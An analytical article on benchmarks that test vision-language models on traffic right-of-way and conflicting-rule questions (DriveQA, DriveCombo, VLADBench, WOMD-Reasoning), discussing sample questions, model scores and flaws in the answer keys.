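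1. It finds an intersection on one of CARLA's maps and traces the roads back a short way, to spots that a car would pass just before entering.
2. It places between one and four cars at these spots, each in a different colour.
3. It gives each car a direction (left, right or straight on), based on the angle between the car's current road and the one it will take.
4. It saves one picture from above and one from the driver's position in the ego vehicle.
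5. It writes questions for the possible combinations of cars and directions. They ask either who has the right of way or in which order the cars should go.

The answers follow from four rules, which the researchers took from driver's handbooks:

- The car that arrived first has the right of way.
- If cars arrive together, the driver on the left yields to the driver on the right.
- A car turning left yields to oncoming traffic, even if it arrived first.
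- Two cars that are both turning left can go without yielding, by passing in front of each other.

DriveQA's rule on left turns settles a question that California's texts do not. In the earlier example, car A reached the all-way stop first, so it could turn before car B under the state's handbook, but it must wait under DriveQA's rule.

### Three cars at a T-junction

In the paper's sample question, three cars arrive at the same time at an intersection without signs or lights. The red car will go straight, and the purple and blue cars will both turn left. The model has to choose the order in which they should proceed:

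- A: red, purple, blue
- B: red, blue, purple
- C: purple, blue, red
- D: blue, purple, red

The picture shows a T-junction from above. The model has to find each car by its colour, see which arm of the junction it is on and work out which cars are to the right of others. It doesn't have to judge timing or look for indicators, because the question states when the cars arrived and where they are going.

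If each car is on a different arm of the junction, most of the layout follows from the wording. Red is going straight, so it must be on the road that continues through the junction. One of the other cars faces red on that road, and the last one is on the side road, which ends at the junction. The car facing red can turn left into the side road, so that road must be on red's right. The picture is needed only to tell whether the car on the side road is purple or blue.

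If it is blue, purple is turning left across red's path and has to yield to red. Purple is also on blue's right, so blue yields to purple. The order is therefore red, purple, blue, which is A. If purple and blue swap places, the same reasoning gives B.

However, this leaves out red and blue. Blue is on red's right, so under the rule for cars that arrive together, red should yield to blue. Red would then wait for blue, blue for purple and purple for red, so nobody could go. California's rule for roads that end at a junction breaks the loop by putting red ahead of blue. DriveQA's four rules don't include it, but in explaining another sample question, Wei and colleagues use a broader principle, that going straight has priority over turning left, which also puts red first.

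GPT-4o and VILA-1.5 chose A, Mini-InternVL chose B, and LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 chose D. A model that mixes up A and B may have misread the picture. D puts red last, which is wrong wherever purple and blue are positioned, so the two LLaVA models probably also had trouble with the rules.

Without looking at the image, a model could also work out from the wording that red goes first, rule out C and D, and guess between the other two. It would be right half the time on questions like this one, compared with 25% by chance.

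### Scores on text and on pictures

When asked to reason step by step and given relevant extracts from the handbooks, GPT-4o scored 97.27% on text questions about intersections and averaged 91.96% across all 19 categories. Its weakest category was speed and distance limits, at 76.72%. Wei and colleagues say that people can get every question right once they have learned the material.

The smaller models did worse on intersections, at least before fine-tuning:

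| Model (parameters) | Question only | With reasoning and extracts | Fine-tuned, with both aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2 billion) | 27.9% | 55.8% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | 42.9% | 61.5% | 85.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 79.7% | 85.0% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 48.2% | 68.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-2 (9 billion) | 58.4% | 77.9% | 91.2% |

These percentages are all consistent with a set of 226 questions, so a one-point gap is only two or three answers. GPT-4o's score is consistent with 214 correct answers out of 220, which suggests that a few of its answers went unscored. If it got all of those wrong, it would still score about 95%.

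The picture questions gave very different results. Each range below shows the lowest and highest scores across four groups of questions. The intersection groups are T-junctions and crossroads, each seen from above and from the driver's position. The sign groups are four types of sign.

| Model | Intersections | Intersections, fine-tuned | Signs | Signs, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-1.5 | 15.5–20.4% | 47.7–57.3% | 21.5–27.8% | 83.1–95.3% |
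| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.1–25.0% | 54.8–70.6% | 21.1–26.6% | 72.2–89.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 18.8–31.0% | 74.4–86.1% | 37.5–52.8% | 82.1–94.5% |
| Mini-InternVL | 24.8–27.8% | 74.3–86.7% | 45.0–65.8% | 91.1–96.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5–60.4% | not tested | 93.8–95.1% | not tested |

GPT-4o recognised about 94% of the signs but answered only 50.5% to 60.4% of the intersection questions correctly. Without fine-tuning, the smaller models mostly scored near chance on intersections, and VILA-1.5 scored below chance in every group. Wei and colleagues attribute the below-chance scores to bias. For instance, a model that keeps picking an option that is rarely correct will do worse than one that guesses at random.

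GPT-4o's high score on signs depends partly on which wrong options are offered. When they came from the same category as the right answer, such as other speed limits for a speed limit sign, its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.4%. It still did much better on signs than on intersections. On text questions, its average fell from 92.0% to 78.9% when it was tested on a harder set of 1,249 questions.

### Knowing a rule and seeing where it applies

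These results suggest that GPT-4o knows the rules of priority but often can't tell how they apply to a picture, and some of the evidence supports this. GPT-4o scored higher when it saw the junction from above (60.4% on T-junctions and 59.1% on crossroads) than from the driver's position (55.1% and 50.5%). The rules are the same in both views, so the loss of five to nine points probably comes from difficulty interpreting the scene. A real car's cameras have a view much closer to the driver's.

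The view can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o still got about 40% of the questions wrong when it could see the entire intersection from above. The text and picture tests also differ in ways other than the picture.

The prompts may have differed between the text and picture tests. GPT-4o scored 97.27% on text with handbook extracts and instructions to reason step by step. Wei and colleagues describe the same aids for their picture tests in general, but they don't list which prompt produced each picture score. The prompt could matter a lot, since the two aids together doubled the smaller Gemma-2's score on text questions about intersections and raised Llama-3.1's by 20 points. If GPT-4o answered the picture questions without these aids, some of the gap between its text and picture scores may come from not being told to reason step by step.

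The questions also differ in difficulty. A model can answer many of the text questions by recalling one rule, such as the one about the green arrow, and GPT-4o's original training data may have included the handbooks. The question about the three cars requires a model to compare several pairs of cars and combine the results into an order. A model could recall each rule and identify each car correctly but still get the order wrong.

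To separate these causes, a tester could describe the same three cars in words, including which arm each one is on. If GPT-4o then got the order right, its mistake would have come from reading the picture. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a text version of this sort for its own benchmark of combined and conflicting rules. Running DriveQA without its pictures would also show how many of GPT-4o's correct answers come from the wording alone.

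### What fine-tuning taught the small models

After fine-tuning on up to 40,000 intersection questions, Mini-InternVL, which has only 2 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o by between 17 and 32 points in all four groups. The pictures therefore contain enough information for a small model to answer correctly most of the time. The test pictures came from CARLA towns that weren't in the training set for that type of intersection, so the model can't simply have memorised particular junctions.

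A fine-tuned model may still have learned patterns that only work in this test. The same script wrote the training and test questions, always from the same four rules and in nearly the same words. The model may have learned to put the car going straight first without checking where that car is. It would also have learned any mistakes in the answers, for instance if the script applied the tie rule literally at T-junctions and had cars on the main road yield to cars from a side road on their right.

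Wei and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on roundabouts, which the main test doesn't include, using 500 questions made from 100 pictures. Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 45.3% to 77.8% and LLaVA-1.6's from 54.4% to 78.9%. The training seems to carry over to a new kind of junction, but the gains could come from better knowledge of the rules, without any improvement in interpreting images, because the sample questions can be answered without the picture. For example, one states that the brown car is already in the roundabout while the red car is entering, and asks who should yield.

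LLaMA-Adapter-v2 seems to need training examples specifically about right of way, since adding another kind of driving data didn't help. It reached 75.4% on intersections when the researchers trained it on DriveQA alone, but only 68.7% when they first trained it on DriveLM, a set of questions about perception, prediction and planning in driving scenes.

### From exam questions to recorded drives

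The researchers used several sets of recorded driving data to test whether a model that learns rules from simulated questions also makes better decisions on real roads.

The models had to predict a car's path over the next three seconds in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. Error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Training on DriveQA reduced InternVL-2.5-8B's average error from 3.06 m to 2.71 m, but its error at three seconds was still 3.73 m, roughly the width of a lane. LLaVA-1.6's average error fell only from 2.98 m to 2.91 m, and its error at two seconds rose slightly.

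These results aren't good evidence about yielding. The test is open-loop, and Wei and colleagues describe nuScenes as generally uneventful, with few signs. A model can get closer to the recorded path by predicting speed a little better on an empty road.

BDD-OIA is more relevant, because it asks which actions are suitable in a scene and why. Here DriveQA helped only in combination with training on BDD-OIA itself:

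| Training of InternVL-2.5-8B | Mean F1, actions | Mean F1, explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| DriveQA only | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| BDD-OIA only | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.31 |

Trained on DriveQA alone, the model got better at giving reasons but worse at choosing actions. Training on exam questions apparently helped only once the model also had examples of the new task, and even then the gain was small. On BDD-X, another set of real drives, adding DriveQA to the task's own training hardly changed the model's predictions of speed and steering.

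Fine-tuning on DriveQA transferred most clearly to real photographs of signs, where it raised VILA-1.5's accuracy from 34.4% to 60.9% and Mini-InternVL's from 57.3% to 68.6%. GPT-4o scored 84.7% without fine-tuning. There was no matching set of real photographs for right of way.

### Limits and newer models

DriveQA uses still images, so the question has to state who arrived first, and a model never has to track arrival order the way a driver at an all-way stop does. The rules are American, and the four used to determine the answers leave out differences between states.

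The script places only vehicles at the intersections, so the picture test has no questions about priority between a car and a person on a crosswalk, as in the earlier example with cars A and B and a pedestrian. Emergency vehicles appear in the text questions but not in the main set of intersection pictures. Other benchmarks use recorded street scenes that include pedestrians.

Wei and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so GPT-4o's scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. There appear to be no published DriveQA results for models released in 2026. The nearest substitute is DrivingVQA, a set of questions with photographs from French driving theory tests. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with no more than about 10 billion parameters on 1,000 of these questions. Qwen3.5-9B scored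 55.8% and Gemma4-E4B 55.2%. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, which is built for driving, came last with 45.5%. These scores aren't directly comparable with DriveQA's, because the French questions have two to four options and cover much more than right of way.

Mammen and colleagues also degraded the photographs with glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens. This raised or lowered accuracy on the French questions by only about two points, but glare alone cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on questions about objects in nuScenes scenes from 42.1% to 29.5%. The models may answer theory questions largely from the wording, as a model could partly do with DriveQA's three cars. The degraded photographs may also have been clear enough for the French questions, which often depend more on driving knowledge than on fine visual detail.

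## DriveCombo: questions in which several rules apply or conflict

A driver waiting to turn left may face a green arrow, an oncoming ambulance and a pedestrian on the crosswalk at once. DriveQA rarely tests such combinations, because most of its questions depend on a single rule or on the four rules it uses to put cars in order. Ma and colleagues released DriveCombo in March 2026 to fill this gap. (The abstract in the conference listing calls it DriveCTR.) It contains about 70,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and four simulated camera images, and covers the rules of the United States, China, the UK, Japan and Australia. In the hardest questions, one rule requires an action that another forbids.

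### The five levels

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supplementary Material for DriveCombo*, give examples of each level:

1. One rule applies. At a junction without lights, an oncoming car has already started its left turn, so the ego vehicle has to yield to it.
2. Several static rules apply. These depend on fixed conditions such as signs, lane markings or the type of road. On a curve at night, one rule allows the driver to slow down and another requires it.
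3. Several dynamic rules apply, which depend on what other road users are doing. The ego vehicle has a green left-turn signal but must wait for an emergency vehicle coming straight through and for a pedestrian on the crosswalk.
4. Static and dynamic rules apply together. The ego vehicle has a green right-turn arrow, but turning would obstruct cars coming from the left.
5. The rules conflict. A driver must change lanes in order to turn, but must not force the cars in the other lane to make room.

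At levels 2 to 4, the correct action satisfies every rule. In all four two-rule examples published for levels 3 and 4, that action is to wait. A model that waits whenever it is unsure would do well on questions like these, even if it didn't understand the rules.

### From traffic codes to simulated scenes

Ma and colleagues used a language model, with human checks, to split traffic codes and driving manuals into single rules. Each rule links one situation to one action. For example, when warning lights flash, the driver must yield to emergency vehicles. The model then labels each rule in three ways:

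- whether it is static or dynamic
- which action it concerns, from a list of 23 that includes overtaking, turning left and yielding
- whether it requires, forbids or permits that action

The researchers pair up rules from the same country that concern the same action. If one rule requires the action and the other forbids it, the pair goes to level 5. Other pairs go to level 2 if both rules are static, level 3 if both are dynamic and level 4 if one is static and the other dynamic. Two speed rules conflict if no speed satisfies both, as with a minimum of 110 km/h on an expressway and a maximum of 30 km/h in thick fog. A language model then discards pairs whose situations can't occur at the same place and time.

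This method limits which conflicts the test includes. It treats a permission and a prohibition as compatible, because the driver can respect both by not acting. It also doesn't pair rules about different actions. For example, it would pair a duty to pull over for an ambulance with a ban on crossing a red light only if the model had given both the same action label.

Each remaining pair becomes a scene in CARLA in four steps:

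1. A language model describes a scene in which both rules apply, then turns the description into a structured list of road users, positions, movements, weather and road type.
2. A program looks up the road layout on a CARLA map and gives each road user a starting position, direction and speed. If two of them would overlap, it tries again.
3. The program works out a path for each road user and writes a file that CARLA can run.
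4. A camera at the front of the ego vehicle records four frames.

The conversion from text to images can lose details. In one published example, the description puts the ego vehicle in the leftmost of three lanes, 200 m before the intersection where it has to exit. The structured list leaves out the lane, the number of lanes and the distance, and adds a traffic light. The final images may therefore show a different scene from the one in the question.

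### A level-5 question about changing lanes

In one published level-5 question, the ego vehicle is approaching traffic lights in a lane for going straight on. The lane to its right is only for right turns, and several cars are moving along it at a steady speed, close together. The navigation system tells the ego vehicle to turn right. The options are:

- A: push its way into the turning lane
- B: make a fast lane change
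- C: keep to the lane it is in
- D: accelerate and cut in front of another car

Two rules apply. A car that has to turn right must move into the right-turn lane, and a car must not change lanes if this would impede other vehicles or force them to let it in. The first rule requires a lane change that the second forbids, so the pair belongs to level 5. The second rule is a duty to yield, because cars already in the lane have priority over a car entering it.

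Ma and colleagues don't mark the correct option, but C seems clearly right, because in the other three the car pushes into a lane that has no gap. The conflict is also milder than it looks, because no law requires the car to turn right at this junction, so it can go straight and take another route.

However, the researchers use a formal ranking of rule categories to choose the answer when rules conflict. From highest to lowest, the categories are pedestrian safety, emergency vehicles, officials directing traffic, traffic lights, traffic signs, road markings, right of way between road users, defensive driving and emergency exceptions. The right-turn lane presumably gets its status from a sign or road markings, both of which rank above right of way. Applied literally, the ranking would require the car to change lanes, and A, B and D would all fit. C is correct only if the rule about the turning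 lane belongs to a lower category, and the ranking doesn't specify which category a rule belongs to.

The image version of this question has another problem. The prompt that Ma and colleagues print for it contains the images, the words "What should the car do?" and the options. A camera can't record a navigation instruction, so a model given only these inputs can't know that the car is supposed to turn right.

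### Scores of the 14 models

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each level. The last column shows level 5 results when the scene is described in words instead of shown in images.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 86.9 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 44.0 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 77.2 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 43.1 | 46.6 |
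| GLM-4.5V | 80.4 | 78.5 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 41.9 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 78.5 | 76.1 | 68.8 | 65.4 | 39.9 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 72.1 | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39.3 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.6 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 62.3 | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.9 | 67.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 37.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.5 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 55.4 | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 74.0 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 63.4 | 33.2 | 36.3 |
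| Gemma 3 12B | 64.3 | 58.7 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 29.5 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.8 | 47.8 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 26.7 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52.5 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 41.9 | 25.7 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 61.7 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 53.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

GPT-5 pro did best at every level with images, but its accuracy fell from 86.91% at level 1 to 72.06% at level 3 and 44.19% at level 5. Every model's accuracy dropped most between levels 4 and 5, by 16 to 30 points. The three weakest models ended up close to chance.

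Difficulty reading the images explains little of this. When Ma and colleagues replaced the images with text, level-5 scores rose by only three to four and a half points, and GPT-5 pro reached 47.42%. Models given the whole scene in words still choose the wrong action more than half the time when rules conflict. Some of the small gain may come from facts that the images can't show, such as navigation instructions. This comparison is much better controlled than DriveQA's because the text and image versions ask the same questions.

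The researchers also gave 30 human drivers 100 random questions from each level, and the drivers got more than 98% right.

All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no published DriveCombo scores for newer ones. The table therefore can't show how well the leading models of late 2026 handle conflicting rules.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and extra rules

Ma and colleagues tried to improve five of the smaller models. They told each model to think step by step, then also gave it five relevant passages from the rule books, and finally fine-tuned it on DriveCombo's training questions as well. Qwen3-VL 8B ended up with the best scores:

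| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.5% | 66.6% | 63.8% | 55.4% | 35.0% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 74.0% | 67.2% | 65.3% | 57.6% | 36.8% |
| Prompt and retrieved rules | 75.8% | 69.1% | 68.4% | 59.7% | 40.9% |
| Both, after fine-tuning | 90.3% | 89.8% | 83.7% | 78.7% | 60.2% |

Prompting and retrieval helped only slightly, which suggests that the model's main problem wasn't ignorance of the individual rules. Fine-tuning helped much more, though the researchers report results for it only in combination with prompting and retrieval. Because the training and test questions come from the same pipeline, fine-tuning may have taught the model how DriveCombo's questions work as well as how traffic rules interact. After fine-tuning, the model still got about 40% of the level-5 questions wrong.

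Ma and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on DriveCombo reduced errors in predicting a car's path on nuScenes by 17.3%, but their averages don't match their own figures for one, two and three seconds ahead. For LLaVA-1.6, those three errors average 2.83 m, not the reported 2.68 m. With the corrected figure, the reduction is about 13%, and DriveCombo's advantage over DriveQA shrinks to less than 10 cm. As with DriveQA, this test provides little evidence about yielding.

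Adding more rules to a scene lowered the scores further. GPT-5 pro's accuracy at level 2 fell from 83.66% in the main test to 77.93% with three rules, 68.67% with four and 61.29% with five. Its accuracy at level 5 fell less, from 44.19% to 42.19%, 37.25% and 34.78%, but it started closer to chance.

Some smaller models dropped well below chance. Llama 3.2 correctly answered 8.71% of the level-5 questions with five rules, about a third of the score expected from random guessing. A model can only score that low by favoring particular wrong answers. The wrong options may be well written, or a sensible reader might often reject the official answer.

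### Who decides the right answer

Ma and colleagues cite China's Road Traffic Safety Law and its implementing regulations for the ranking that settles level-5 questions, and they use the same ranking for all five countries. The ranking puts officials above traffic lights, which would be widely accepted because the Vienna Convention does the same. But it also puts emergency vehicles above traffic lights, while Britain's Highway Code puts the lights first. If a British question had an ambulance waiting behind a car at a red light, DriveCombo's official answer could contradict the Code.

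The models did not do much better on the Chinese questions, as they should have if this were the main reason for the low scores. The six proprietary models averaged 42.41% at level 5 on the Chinese questions, 42.71% on the American ones and 41.29% on the British ones. Their scores were lower for Australia (37.90%) and Japan (37.26%), but they also did worse on those countries' easier questions. From level 4 to level 5, their scores fell by 24 to 27 points in every country, so any fault in the answer key that causes this drop must affect the Chinese questions too.

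One possible fault comes from splitting laws into single rules. In another published level-5 question, a collision completely blocks the ego vehicle's lane. Cones surround the crash, the line to the left is solid, and there is no oncoming traffic. One rule forbids crossing the line, and another requires drivers to change lanes when an accident or temporary traffic control alters the permitted direction of travel. The options include waiting and crossing the line. Crossing is correct if the cones count as on-site traffic control, which ranks above road markings, but waiting is correct if the crash counts as an emergency exception, which ranks last.

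Lawmakers often settle cases like this with an exception. Rule 165 of The Highway Code bans overtaking across double white lines if the nearer one is solid, but refers drivers to Rule 129, which, as printed in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, lets them cross the line if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. According to Streetwise, a government website in Western Australia, drivers there may cross a continuous centre line to avoid an obstruction if they have a clear view and it is safe. The California DMV handbook is stricter. When their side of the road is closed or blocked, drivers may cross double solid yellow lines only if signs direct them to, so cones alone might not be enough.

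So the answer depends on the country and on the kind of line, and in each of these places the rule and its exception form a single instruction. A pipeline that separates them can create a conflict that the law doesn't contain. The models may also not have been told which country's law to apply. Ma and colleagues write that every prompt names the country, but the test prompts they print have no place for the country's name.

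The instructions for writing level-5 questions may have made matters worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions from a prompt that required borderline scenes, which "should not fully satisfy any single rule". The correct answer had to be "counterintuitive but reasonable", and the safest option was not supposed to be right every time. The last instruction is sensible because it stops a model from scoring well by always choosing to wait. But if it is unclear whether a rule applies, it can also be unclear which answer is right.

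GPT-5 pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked every question, and the researchers kept only those that all three approved. Human experts reviewed a random 5% of them. When the same three models were later tested, they chose the approved answer less than half the time at level 5. As checkers, they had been given the official answer and an explanation of it, which helps explain the difference. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the answers are correct, because they might have accepted a plausible explanation for an answer they would not have given themselves.

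The published materials contain at least two mistakes. The prompt for writing level-1 questions includes a sample question about an ambulance whose explanation supports option A, but the marked answer is B. A level-2 example asks for the maximum speed and relies on a rule about fog, but its scene contains no fog. These could be slips in preparing the appendix, and they don't show how many of the 70,000 questions contain errors.

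The human test is the best evidence that the answer key is correct. If the 98% is an average over equal numbers of questions from each level, the drivers must have got more than 90% of the level-5 questions right, which would mean that few of the answers are disputed. But Ma and colleagues don't report the drivers' level-5 score separately, or say where the drivers had learned to drive or whether they could see the relevant rules. A score of 98% on the laws of five countries would be surprising from someone who had studied only one country's laws.

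Disputed answers therefore probably explain some of the low level-5 scores, but how many is unknown. The results for levels 1 to 4 are more reliable because their answers don't depend on the ranking. GPT-5 pro's drop from 86.91% to 69.82% over those levels is good evidence that it has trouble combining rules even when they are compatible.

A simple experiment would be to put the nine-part ranking in the prompt for the level 5 questions, which nobody appears to have done. If scores rose sharply, the models had failed mostly because they didn't know the researchers' convention. If scores stayed low, either the models can't apply a ranking or the official answers don't follow it consistently. Human experts could find out which by answering the same questions with the ranking in front of them.

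Someone has to rank the rules before the car drives. Censi and colleagues wanted public regulations to set the ranking for rules that affect safety, but developers often decide for themselves. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), for instance, ranks staying in lane above keeping to a minimum speed, so in one of its simulations the car stopped behind a stationary vehicle instead of changing lanes.

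### Fifteen simulated drives

Ma and colleagues also built a small closed-loop test that doesn't use the multiple-choice answers. They converted some of their scenes into 15 short routes for Bench2Drive, a set of driving tests in CARLA, and ran two end-to-end driving models from 2023 on them. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for offences.

| Model | Driving score, Bench2Drive | Driving score, DriveCombo | Success rate, Bench2Drive | Success rate, DriveCombo |
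|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 45.81 | 27.59 | 16.36% | 13.33% |
| VAD | 42.35 | 26.68 | 15% | 13.33% |

The driving scores fell by more than a third, but the success rates hardly changed. Each model succeeded on two of the 15 routes (13.33%), and one more success would have put it above its usual rate. The researchers attribute the lower scores to more complex rules, more interaction with traffic and greater risk, but the test can't separate these. To separate them, the researchers could run each route again without the road user or sign that makes the second rule apply.

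Both models were also far behind the best available by late 2026. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their model, SafeDriveVLA, achieved a driving score of 88.16 on Bench2Drive, nearly twice UniAD's. They don't use DriveCombo's routes, but they test a conflict much like the one in the lane-change question, where following the navigation instruction would be unsafe. The existing models they tested all did much worse when the instruction and the scene conflicted. SafeDriveVLA predicts what would happen if it followed the instruction exactly, which helps it judge whether that is safe. Under unsafe instructions it had 38 collisions, compared with 60 for the best version of an earlier model, SimLingo.

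## Questions drawn from recorded street scenes

DriveQA's pictures of junctions come from a simulator and contain only vehicles. Recordings of real traffic also contain pedestrians, cyclists and vans parked in the wrong place. Several research groups have turned such recordings into questions for vision-language models. The groups still have to decide which answers are correct, because a recording shows what people did, which may differ from what the law required.

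### VLADBench's right-of-way questions

Li, Tian and colleagues introduced VLADBench in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025). It has about 12,000 questions on scenes from 12 public datasets. Five annotators labelled the scenes by hand and two researchers checked the results. Most questions list 4 to 10 possible answers.

The part on traffic knowledge covers traffic lights, signs, road markings and right of way. In their supplement, Li, Tian and colleagues define right of way as the legal right of a person or vehicle to go before the ego vehicle at an intersection or elsewhere on the road. One of the 309 questions on right of way has the ego vehicle turning left at an intersection without signals while oncoming vehicles turn right, and the model must determine who has the right of way.

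The cars are heading for the same road. In California, the general rule on left turns requires the ego vehicle to wait. In China, Article 52 of the regulations implementing the traffic law instead requires a car turning right at an intersection without signals to yield to an oncoming car turning left. VLADBench's recordings come from several countries, but the question as printed doesn't name one.

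The table shows scores out of 100 for some of the models:

| Model | Right of way | Traffic lights | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 81.4 | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| DriveLM 4B | 81.4 | 75.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 80.6 | 74.5 | 65.1 |
| InternVL2 4B | 80.6 | 69.5 | 34.0 |
| InternVL2 4B, fine-tuned on driving data | 80.6 | 74.9 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.0 | 66.8 | 64.1 |
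| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 22.7 | 60.9 | 32.1 |
| Dolphins | 21.1 | 42.9 | 25.0 |

The scores overstate accuracy because 20 of the 100 points are for answering in the required format. A model that always used that format would score 20 if every answer were wrong, and between 28 and 40 if it guessed, depending on the number of options. The top score of 81.4 corresponds to 237 correct answers out of 309, or 77%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 43.0 corresponds to about 29%, if all its answers were in the right format.

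Many of the models seem to do better on right of way than on signs, the reverse of GPT-4o's results on DriveQA. But the right-of-way scores are suspiciously similar. InternVL2 4B ties on right of way with Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a model 18 times its size that does far better on signs. Fine-tuning InternVL2 on driving data raised its score on signs by 27 points but did not change its right-of-way score.

One possible explanation is that about three quarters of the questions have the same correct answer, such as that the ego vehicle should yield. A model that usually gave this answer would score about 80, and one that usually gave the opposite answer would score very low, as MiniCPM-V did. Li, Tian and colleagues could rule this out by publishing how often each answer is correct. Until then, a score of 80 is weak evidence that a model can work out who has priority.

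Both of the right-of-way questions printed in the paper are about vehicles only, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 309 involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or how many involve a mixed interaction. VLADBench tests some of the skills for pedestrians separately. One task is to judge whether a vulnerable road user intends to cross the ego vehicle's path. GPT-4o scored 51.1 on it, while InternLM-XComposer2.5 came first with 88.2 but scored 32.7 on right of way. Another task, with 99 questions, includes gestures that pedestrians use to claim priority or give it up. GPT-4o had the highest score on that task, 58.8.

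### GPT-4's account of who will yield

Waymo has published the recorded movements of road users in a collection called the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *WOMD-Reasoning*, used it to produce questions about who will yield and why, in four steps:

1. A program describes each scene in words, including the position, speed and direction of each road user, the traffic lights, the stop signs and the crosswalks. It adds where everyone is three seconds later.
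2. GPT-4 Turbo reads the description and writes questions and answers about these facts.
3. It then writes a question about how the ego vehicle and each other road user will interact. If both are vehicles and traffic rules or signals govern their movements, the prompt tells GPT-4 to work out who yields from the rules. If a vehicle and a pedestrian are in conflict, the prompt says that the vehicle should generally yield. Otherwise GPT-4 looks for a pattern such as overtaking.
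4. Finally, it writes one question about what the ego vehicle intends to do, taking all the interactions into account.

The *WOMD-Reasoning* dataset has about 2.9 million questions on 63,000 scenes. Of these questions, 346,000 are about interactions and 63,000 are about intentions. In a typical answer, another car will yield to the ego vehicle because the other car is stopped at a stop sign and the ego vehicle doesn't have one.

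Four people checked 1,610 of the answers. They judged 91.0% of the interaction answers and 87.5% of the intention answers correct. If the sample is typical, about 31,000 of the interaction answers are wrong. Li, Fan and colleagues don't say whether the checkers compared the answers with the recording or with the traffic rules.

The researchers fine-tuned the vision-language model LLaVA on the dataset. They also trained Motion-LLaVA, a version that takes the recorded movements as input instead of a picture. GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers from 0 to 10. On questions about interactions and intentions, LLaVA scored 0.91 before fine-tuning and 6.14 afterwards, and Motion-LLaVA scored 6.76. When the researchers gave Motion-LLaVA a correct description of the current scene, its score rose to 7.64, so some of its mistakes came from errors about the facts of the scene.

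GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and graded the responses, so a model could earn a high score by learning to repeat GPT-4's mistakes. Li, Fan and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they gave Motion-LLaVA's answers on interactions to MultiPath++, which proposes six possible paths for a vehicle. The distance between the vehicle's real end point and the nearest proposed one fell from 1.27 m to 1.18 m, and the share of cases in which all six paths missed fell from 12.6% to 11.7%. The answers therefore contain some useful information about what drivers will do next.

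Each question on interactions pairs the ego vehicle with one other road user, so none involves a mixed interaction, in which the ego vehicle has to settle priority with both a vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist. The questions on intentions can involve one, since the answer has to cover everyone nearby, but the paper doesn't give a count. Someone with the dataset could get one by searching for such scenes.

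### Who will yield and who must

"Who will yield?" and "who must yield?" have the same answer when everyone obeys the law. Most drivers do, but some push in, and others with the right of way wave a car through. In both cases, the recording shows someone yielding who wasn't legally required to.

In one of the scenes that Li, Fan and colleagues print, the ego vehicle seems to commit a traffic offence. It is 3 m before a crosswalk, doing 8 m/s (18 mph) and accelerating, and its light is red. Three seconds later it is 13 m further on. Stopping before the crosswalk would have required braking at 10.7 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage, so it almost certainly drove on to the crosswalk on red, unless the recorded light was meant for another lane. Even if it was turning right, which American states generally allow on red, it should have stopped first.

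After those three seconds, the ego vehicle has slowed to 3 m/s, and a car that was crossing the intersection is now just ahead of it. GPT-4 could therefore answer that the ego vehicle yields to this car because the ego vehicle's light is red. That would fairly describe both the law and the outcome, but a model trained on it wouldn't learn that the ego vehicle had passed a red light. The ego vehicle's intention is harder to get right. If GPT-4 follows the rules, it will write that the ego vehicle intends to stop at the light, which the recording contradicts.

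The rule for pedestrians causes a different error. GPT-4 is told that vehicles should generally yield to pedestrians, which is sensible advice for a driver, but California law sometimes requires pedestrians outside crosswalks to yield. In those cases, GPT-4's explanation of who must yield would be legally wrong even if the car did stop.

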